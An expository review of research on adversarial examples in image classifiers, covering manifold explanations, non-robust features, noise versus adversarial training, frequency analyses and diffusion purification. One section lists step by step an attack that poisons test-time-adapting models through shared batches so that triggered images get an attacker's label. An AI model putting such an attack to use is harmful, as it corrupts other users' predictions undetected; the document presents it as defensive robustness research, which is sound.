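Attacks that avoided the manifold had to move the image at most 3% farther. Adding only the on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation produced 2% to 8% of the full perturbation's change in the class scores. Step 3 clearly holds in this sense.

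The evidence for the dimples is much weaker. Fawzi and colleagues proved a square-root rule, which predicts that an attacker confined to a randomly oriented subspace with the same dimension as the estimated manifold would need 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the unrestricted distance. The measured multiples are similar, and they exceed the predictions only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lay more along the manifold than random vectors do. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves like their flat example because a linear classifier can already separate its digits well, but they do not offer this explanation for ImageNet.

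### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors by searching over the six numbers used to generate each FONTS image. For other datasets, they searched over the inputs of generative models, one per class, so that the altered image would still belong to its class. The changes were visible and meaningful, such as a bolder letter or an 8 without its tail. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

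As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more data reduces. Better accuracy on clean images therefore protects a network against on-manifold attacks, but not against attacks that leave the manifold.

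Gilmer and colleagues showed that extremely accurate networks can still have errors on the data manifold close to almost every point. Their manifold consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must decide which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack confined to the spheres still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, compared with 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere.

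High dimension explains this. If a network mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of one in ten million, the upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error is 0.23. In 20 dimensions it would be about 1.2, more than the sphere's radius, so it would hardly constrain the network. The spheres disprove the claim that adversarial examples must be off-manifold, but they are a poor model of photographs. Their manifold has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, whereas the manifold of natural images seems to have very few dimensions compared with the space around it. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies 6.59 away on average. A real network with an error rate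 of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone did not force them to be that close.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for errors of this kind in pictures of objects. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional models from 11 categories, choosing the camera and lights at random from known ranges. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and varies the camera or lights within those ranges, without using gradients, to find an image that the network misclassifies. Camera changes fooled a ResNet-18 for 71% of the starting images, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range. Lighting changes fooled it for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. A vision transformer was more vulnerable, at 85% for camera changes and 65% for lighting changes.

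These errors need no added noise, and a robot could encounter them just by moving its camera. But the ResNet-18 was only 75% accurate on randomly chosen views of the same objects, and the transformer 58%. With so many errors among ordinary images, finding one near a correctly classified image isn't surprising. A small camera movement can also change many pixels considerably, so the percentages can't be compared with pixel budgets such as 8/255. Madan and colleagues found similar errors near ImageNet photographs using a model that generates new viewpoints, although nobody can be sure that its images stay on the manifold.

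The same researchers also tested nearly perfect classifiers on simple numerical data. CMA-Search found errors near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the data needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions, ten million training points were not enough. Gilmer and colleagues' PGD attack had found no errors below 100 dimensions, perhaps partly because PGD works poorly on low-dimensional data.

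The Squiggles experiment is the best evidence that most adversarial errors require leaving the manifold. Kindermans and Staats attacked their network by changing the shape of the curve, and recomputed after each attack whether the curve crossed itself. The most effective of nine attack sizes left accuracy at 94.8%, compared with 12.86% when they attacked the pixels. The remaining on-manifold errors tended to involve curves close to changing their true label, which people also found ambiguous. However, the network's training curves covered their manifold better than any collection of photographs covers its own.

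### Perturbations that teach a network

"Off-manifold" suggests that adversarial noise has nothing to do with natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that it carries a good deal of information about them. Their main experiment ran as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and add a small adversarial perturbation that makes the network predict it.
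3. Relabel the image with that wrong class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Yet a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it classified 87.9% correctly, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

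A stricter version of the experiment changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible animal would call test dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the correct class in natural photographs.

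Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful, non-robust features. For a two-class problem with labels *y* = ±1, a feature *f* is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unperturbed images but not under adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including faint ones, which an attacker can reverse.

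Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable adversarial robustness. Adversarial vulnerability thus depends on the features in the training data as well as on how networks learn.

### Why ignoring faint features costs accuracy

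Suppose a classifier measures two features of each image. A visible feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The texture predicts the class better because it varies so little within each class. Its sign gives the right label for 97.7% of images, compared with 84.1% for the visible feature.

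An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can turn +0.1 into −0.1, so the texture points to the wrong class. The same budget barely affects the visible feature. The table shows the accuracy of three linear classifiers, assuming both measurements are independent and normally distributed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of both measurements | 98.7% | 9.0% |
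| Best weights for images with added noise (σ = 0.2) | 89.2% | 76.1% |
| Visible feature only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Noise training protects this classifier well, but it does so by making the classifier rely less on a measurement that was correct 97.7% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar result for adversarial training on two Gaussian classes. When the attacker is allowed larger perturbations, the classifier puts less weight on directions in which the data vary little.

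The loss isn't inevitable in every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe one in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training could match the accuracy of normal training when given about 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Extra data can help when the visible features are sufficient but hard to learn, unlike in the example above.

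### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that attackers do not need such features. He pictured the gradient as having an on-manifold part, which carries features, and a random off-manifold part, and designed an attack to use only the latter. It pushes a CIFAR-10 image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same data, correct. The attack therefore avoids patterns that all the networks have learned from the data, because these would fool the other ten as well.

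The table compares these perturbations with ordinary PGD ones. The last two columns come from repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with a fixed rule that moves every label to the next class.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on correct labels after training on the perturbed images | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
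| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations made the target network misclassify images almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the correct classes. He did not measure where the perturbations lie relative to the manifold, so calling them off-manifold is an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

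He also built a dataset of images that are nearly all black or nearly all white, in which no faint pattern predicts the label. On this dataset, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after training a ResNet-18 to fit 10,000 images, a tenth of them mislabelled, he could flip almost any test prediction with a change of 0.01 per pixel. The vulnerability came entirely from fitting the wrong labels, and stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

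Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that such perturbations exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features. They argue that fixing a network's bugs would still leave it vulnerable through the useful features. They also think the result supports their explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks. In their own tests, the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for another network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit that trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them.

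*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls the featureless kind "adversarial bugs". It also confirms that networks learn the non-robust features even when the visible content of every training image points to the wrong class.

Shamir and colleagues explain the mislabelled-image experiment differently. In their model, the perturbations move images across the first network's decision boundary. A new network trained on the moved images, with the new labels, forms a similar boundary and so classifies clean images well without any special features. Nakkiran's result conflicts with the simplest form of this explanation, because his perturbations also crossed the first network's boundary but the new network did not recreate it. The direction of the crossing evidently matters, and the directions that help the new network are those that separately trained networks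 share.

### Features that share space inside a network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their side effects on a chosen target add up.

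One experiment used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making each feature active less often led the network to store more of them in overlapping directions, known as superposition, and generally made it more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18 models for ImageNet, superposition could be measured only indirectly, by training a second network to describe the model's activity with a few features at a time. This second network described the more robust models more accurately. PGD images also activated about 351 features in the final stage, compared with 126 for clean images.

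Results from the small network support a causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in real models, so they don't know how much of the vulnerability it explains there. If they are right, a perturbation looks like noise because it mixes small amounts of many unrelated features, each of which is useful in some photographs. The mixture would be unnatural even though the individual features are not. Because those features are useful, a network could not learn to ignore the perturbation simply by ignoring all of them.

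### The uncertain manifold and the two parts of a perturbation

Whether a faint feature counts as on- or off-manifold depends on how researchers estimate the manifold. The ratios that Shamir and colleagues report imply manifolds of 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and about 3,600 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues estimated only about 20 dimensions for single ImageNet classes. The generative models of Stutz and colleagues worked well on simple characters but poorly on photographs of faces, and most of the "on-manifold" faces looked unrealistic.

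Autoencoders also discard fine detail, which then counts as off-manifold. Similarly, a flat approximation built from the 216 main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 leaves out 5% of the variance. Colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical photograph lies about 3.1 away from its reconstruction. The average adversarial perturbation in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test had a length of about 0.3. A pattern of that size could easily be a natural one that the approximation leaves out.

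A perturbation measured as 97% off-manifold may still consist partly of features that predict the class. If adversarial noise mixes meaningless off-manifold changes with predictive features, discounting off-manifold directions removes only the meaningless changes. That would help against Nakkiran's perturbations if they are as random as he supposes, but an attacker could return to ordinary PGD and use the predictive features.

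The protection could still be large if the autoencoder's manifold contained everything a network needs. On CIFAR-10, an attacker confined to the manifold needed an average L2 distance of 1.87, compared with 0.30 without that restriction. This is slightly more than the 1.74 that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. To get this protection, a network would have to ignore the other 2,944 directions completely, but noise training only reduces its sensitivity to them. If some of those directions hold predictive features, the network must either give up the accuracy they provide or remain vulnerable to attacks along them.

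## Training for one kind of robustness and testing for the other

Noise training reduces a network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes but does not eliminate it, so we can only find out by measurement whether an attacker can exploit what remains. The direct test in step 4 scores the same network both on corrupted images and under attack.

### Corruption-trained networks under attack

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports both scores for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The researchers further trained a standard network, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to half the images in every batch. Noise this heavy pushes many colour values past black or full brightness, so the researchers clipped them to those limits. After clipping, the noise still moves an image an average L2 distance of about 135.

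They also developed adversarial noise training (ANT), the source of the learned noise in Mintun and colleagues' comparison. A small generator network learns which kind of noise fools the classifier most often, while the classifier trains on that noise:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, φ for the generator's, *p*_φ for the distribution of the noise and *L* for the loss. Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the average:

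$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

An ordinary attacker sees the image before choosing a perturbation, but ANT's generator sets only the distribution that the noise is drawn from. In the basic version, it must also draw each pixel's noise independently.

These restrictions remove most of an attacker's power. To change the standard ResNet-50's label for the median image, Gaussian noise needed a length of 39.0, while the generator's noise needed 16.2. Optimising the distribution made random noise about 2.4 times as effective. At this resolution, a perturbation that follows the gradient is hundreds of times as effective, because it coordinates its changes across all the pixels.

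The table shows accuracy on clean images, on ImageNet-C and under attack. One column leaves out the three noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise. The L2 attack is DDN and the L-infinity attack is PGD, each with 200 steps.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | L2 attack, limit 0.12 | L-infinity attack, limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
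| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| ANT | 75.7% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training improved accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 percentage points, but the attacks were extremely weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the attacked photograph as an 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. The common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is 31 times larger. Even under this weak attack, the network trained on Gaussian noise lost almost two thirds of its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network lost two percentage points. The most attack-resistant of the four networks had the worst ImageNet-C score.

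The same experiments show that a network's tolerance of random noise can grow much faster than the distance to its nearest errors. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change a label was 39.0 for the standard network, 74.8 after Gaussian noise training and 136.7 after ANT. The square-root rule, which divides these lengths by 388, predicts median distances to the nearest error of roughly 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35. If accuracy falls linearly between no attack and the attack limit of 0.12, the L2 attack results imply distances of only about 0.09, 0.12 and 0.12. The rule therefore fits the standard network well but fails for the other two. ANT increased the median noise length 3.5 times but the median distance by only about a third. In earlier tests by Ford and colleagues, noise training also increased the tolerated noise more than the distance, though the difference was smaller.

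The benefit was larger on MNIST, where Gaussian noise training raised accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6% under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. MNIST is a favourable case, though, because a network can easily ignore small changes to black-and-white digits.

Noise is only one kind of corruption, so a more varied training set might protect better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested this with ten changes: Gaussian noise, blur, periodic artefacts, covered patches, shifts, rotations, vertical flips, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour. They trained a ResNet-18 with all ten on a five-class subset of ImageNet and measured the share of clean accuracy that survived each change φ:

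$$R^{\phi}=\frac{A_\phi}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

*A* is accuracy, so a score of 1 means that the change does not reduce accuracy. Training on the ten kinds of corruption raised the average score over them from 0.85 to 0.97, but it gave essentially no protection against PGD. The standard network scored 0.00 under PGD and the augmented one scored 0.01. When Laugros and colleagues computed the PGD perturbations on a different network and transferred them, both networks scored 0.73.

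This seems to conflict with the ten-point gain for the noise-trained ResNet-50, but the attacks differed in size. Laugros and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 0.005 to 0.05, which is 5 to 50 times the limit in the ImageNet test. Moving the nearest error slightly farther from an image helps only against attacks that could barely reach it before. Noise was also only one of the ten changes used in training, and the theory gives less reason to expect the other nine to protect a model.

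Laugros and colleagues also trained each network on nine of the changes and tested it on the one left out. The score on unseen Gaussian noise rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. If training on the other nine changes had made the network less sensitive to off-manifold directions in general, that score should have risen much more.

### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images

Training for adversarial robustness seems more likely to improve robustness to corruptions than the reverse, because a network that withstands the worst small perturbation should also withstand random ones many times larger. But the published results appear to contradict each other.

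In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about ten points. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on reduced contrast, and these two corruptions account for almost half of the total loss. Part of the rest reflects the network's lower accuracy on clean images. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelation, and slightly on frosted glass and JPEG compression. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 had similarly low accuracy on fog (4.6%) and reduced contrast (9.3%).

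Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced the poor results to the size of the training perturbations. Earlier studies had mostly tested existing networks, whose developers had chosen the size with attacks in mind. Kireev and colleagues instead trained ResNet-18 networks with many different limits ε and kept the one that was most accurate on corrupted images. They computed each training perturbation with a single gradient step of full length:

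$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\quad\text{for L2},\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\quad\text{for L-infinity}$$

One attack step works as well as many when ε is small. For larger L-infinity limits, such as 8/255, the experiments used ten-step PGD. Choosing ε on four separate validation corruptions almost always gave the same value as choosing it on the test corruptions, so the gains do not come from tuning ε on the test corruptions.

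Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 82.7%, from about 74.6% with standard training. With the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly lower than with standard training. The next table shows results for L2 limits.

| L2 limit in training | Average on CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
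| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

The two sets of results are compatible. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast at every perturbation size tested. With small perturbations, gains on noise, blur and compression outweigh this loss, but with large ones the losses offset the gains and clean accuracy falls too. The ImageNet networks that did badly had trained with perturbations chosen for adversarial robustness. The dataset also matters, as the large gains have so far appeared only on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best L2 limit raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

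Even a limit as small as 0.1 can help with the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which has a length between 2.2 and 5.3. By the factor of 55 for CIFAR-10, a model that withstands the worst perturbation of length 0.1 should also withstand random noise up to a length of roughly 5.5.

Kireev and colleagues also attacked their networks with APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, at L2 limits from 0.05 to 0.5. The adversarially trained networks they had selected for corruption accuracy were substantially more robust than the standard one. A single network can thus improve on both tests, but the best training settings for each differ. Raising the training limit from 0.1 to 0.5, a common choice for L2 robustness, lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by four points.

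### Why noise training leaves a gap

Kireev and colleagues' comparison also helps explain why the benefit is so one-sided. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of colour values. Noise training therefore minimises the average loss on a thin shell around each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{d}}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

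For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.05, the shell has a radius of about 2.77. A network trained only on images with this much noise had its lowest loss near that σ. Its loss was higher on noisier images and even on cleaner ones, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting.

Leaving half of each batch clean and adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the other half raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On the ImageNet subset, mixing in clean images reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The loss still peaked at an intermediate noise level of about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. Adversarially trained networks showed no such peak.

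Small adversarial perturbations end far inside the shell, in a region that noise training hardly samples. ANT's noise had a length of 135, over a thousand times that of the L2 perturbations in the attack. A network can do well on the shell and at its centre without being flat in between, which may be why ANT increased noise tolerance so much more than adversarial distance.

Adversarial training also improves accuracy on corrupted images when added to the strongest augmentation methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the signals inside the network as well as the pixels. Adding it to DeepAugment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.3% to 87.8%, and adding it to AugMix with a penalty on inconsistent predictions raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%. Adversarial training therefore probably provides some robustness that these augmentations don't.

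### Whether the two kinds of robustness are independent

Laugros and colleagues also tested their PGD-trained network on the ten changes. Its average score was 0.85, the same as the standard network's. Because neither kind of training had improved the average on the other kind of test, they concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

The individual scores do not support such a strong conclusion. PGD training raised the score on Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and on blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score on contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, on brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and on shifts from 0.89 to 0.81. The average stayed the same because the gains and losses happened to cancel. Laugros and colleagues had deliberately kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on one kind also helped with the others. If they had kept three kinds of noise and four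 of blur, as in ImageNet-C, the average would probably have favoured adversarial training.

The choice of summary score can also determine whether adversarial training appears to help against corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%. Yet the paper's version of the mCE, which divides by the standard network's errors, rose from 100 to 108, a worse score. A ratio gives great weight to corruptions that the standard network handles easily. On brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which is only eight points but a factor of 2.6.

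The evidence fits a partial link between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, strong for noise and some kinds of blur but negative for fog and contrast. Fog and contrast changes are among the corruptions least clearly off the manifold, so worse performance on them after adversarial training does not count against the idea that this training flattens a network's output off the manifold. It does show that a network's average performance across corruptions is a poor guide to its response to off-manifold changes.

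### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain the split between noise and fog in terms of frequency rather than the manifold. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into striped wave patterns. The broad stripes (low frequencies) carry large shapes and gradual shading, and the fine stripes (high frequencies) carry texture and grain. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it drowns out fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

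They hypothesize that noise augmentation and adversarial training make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. This agrees with the linear model, in which noise training mainly suppresses directions along which images vary little, such as high frequencies in photographs.

They tested the hypothesis by mapping each network's sensitivity to individual frequencies:

1. For each frequency, construct a pattern *U* of length 1 that contains only that frequency.
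2. Add the pattern to each colour channel of a test image, X̃ = X + *rvU*, where *v* sets its length and *r* is +1 or −1 at random.
3. Measure the error rate over many images.
4. Plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

The result is a Fourier heat map. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used *v* = 4 and 1,000 test images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but made the network slightly more vulnerable at the lowest ones. On ImageNet, with *v* = 15.7, noise augmentation had the same effect.

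A second test used random noise of length 8, filtered to contain only certain frequencies. The standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better when it contained high frequencies.

The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for a WideResNet-28-10. The "low-pass filter" network had standard training, but a filter removed the high frequencies from the images it received. AutoAugment is a mixture of image operations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test corruptions.

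| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 67.7% | 73.2% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 91.6% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% |

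These averages are safer to cite than the drop in accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe contrast change, a result that the same paper's text attributes to Ford and colleagues. An accuracy of 85.66% at the highest severity would be surprising, because the standard network in the table averages only 82.3% over all severities of contrast. Some discussions give nearly the same numbers for fog, but Yin and colleagues' standard network reaches only 74.3% on the most severe fog.

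The low-pass filter is a problem for step 2 because it raised the average as much as noise augmentation did, simply by discarding fine detail. Such a filter removes high-frequency changes whether or not they leave the manifold, and the network remains exposed to low-frequency changes that do leave it. The frequency account also fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that noise training increased errors on the smoother patterns of plasma and brown noise. Noise training may have made networks insensitive to fine grain but not to unnatural changes in general.

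Fine detail also contains useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs that retained only high frequencies. The networks were about 50% accurate, although people could hardly see anything in the pictures.

The account has limits, especially for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues added random noise to every training image, matching the noise's energy at each frequency to that of fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so matching the frequencies was evidently not enough. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but cannot ignore low ones, which contain most of the picture.

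### Where attackers go after training

Some defences compress or smooth the image to try to remove adversarial noise, assuming that the noise is high-frequency. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by computing PGD perturbations for whole test sets and averaging their frequency content. Perturbations for the standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like natural images.

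An attacker therefore doesn't have to use the frequencies that a network has learned to ignore. In the heat maps, a standard network errs at nearly every frequency even without an optimised perturbation, so Yin and colleagues expected a search restricted to low frequencies to succeed easily. They didn't measure the perturbations that fool a noise-trained network, but its heat map resembles that of the adversarially trained one, so the same shift is likely.

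An attack on frequencies can use the same pattern for every image and doesn't need the network's gradient. Adding a single wave pattern of length 24 lowered accuracy on ImageNet below 10% for some frequencies, though people could still recognise the photographs. This pattern is much longer than the perturbations in the PGD tests, but much shorter than the Gaussian noise that ordinary networks tolerate. In the ResNet-50 tests, the median image withstood random noise up to a length of 39.

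### Attacks on networks that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation updates part of a network while it is in use, training it on each batch of incoming, unlabelled images, for instance to make its predictions more confident. This can recover much of the accuracy lost to corruptions the developers didn't anticipate. But the images in a batch then affect each other's predictions, so an attacker who submits images to the batch can affect how the network classifies other people's images.

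Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that exploits this. The targets are images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, which could be a sticker on an object in front of a camera. The attacker has a copy of the original network but can't see other users' images and doesn't know which adaptation method the system uses. The attack works as follows:

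1. Split the attacker's own images at random into pretend victims with the trigger, helpers with small perturbations, and unchanged bystanders.
2. Adjust the perturbations so that the network gives the pretend victims a chosen wrong label while its predictions for the bystanders change little.
3. Repeat with many random splits, so that the perturbations work in any company.
4. Submit the perturbed images to the system in the same batch as the real victims.

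Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, the models gave the attacker's label to 79% to 96% of the triggered images in CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% in ImageNet-C. Without the attack, the figure never exceeded 4%. The overall distribution of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator watching for a surge in one label would probably not notice the attack.

The success rates cover only images that carry the trigger and share a batch with the attacker's images. The perturbations were also as large as 16/255 in L-infinity, twice the common CIFAR-10 limit. The attack works through the adaptation itself, so it does not test whether a fixed network resists off-manifold noise. But it shows that the mechanism behind a system's good score on corrupted images can also expose the system to a new kind of attack.

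Existing defences helped unevenly. Discarding images with uncertain predictions failed because the attacker's images produced unusually confident ones. Replacing batch averages with medians inside the network still left the attack's success rate at about 80%. Averaging the network's parameters over time worked best, cutting the success rate to about 13%. But the rate rose to about 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen also blurred, cropped or flipped the attacker's images, even though they had not optimised the attack against that defence.

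## Removing noise from the image before classifying it

With noise training, the classifier must learn which changes to ignore. Developers can instead use a filter to remove noise and produce a natural-looking image before classification. If the filter mapped every perturbed image to a point on the manifold near the original, the classifier would never receive an off-manifold change, so its sensitivity to such changes wouldn't matter.

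### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built such a filter from a diffusion model and called it DiffPure. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining. The method works as follows:

1. Shrink the values of the incoming image *x* slightly and add Gaussian noise, which gives √α·*x* + √(1 − α)·ε. Here ε is noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen diffusion time *t*\* grows.
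2. Run the diffusion model backwards from *t*\* to 0. At each small step, the model estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly set the noise level *t*\* to 0.1, on a scale where 1 means pure noise. Too little noise leaves the adversarial perturbation intact, and too much erases the object.

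They had two reasons to expect this to work. Added noise should drown the perturbation, and they proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow steadily more alike as the noise increases. The diffusion model has also learned only from natural images, so it should produce natural images. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper that disputes this expectation, quote a formula for it from earlier work. A perfect diffusion model turns the input *x* into the image x̂ with a probability proportional to

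$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat x-x\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability density of natural images. The first factor is close to zero off the manifold, and the second favours images close to the input. The output should therefore be a natural image near the perturbed one, and for a slightly perturbed cat that is nearly always a cat.

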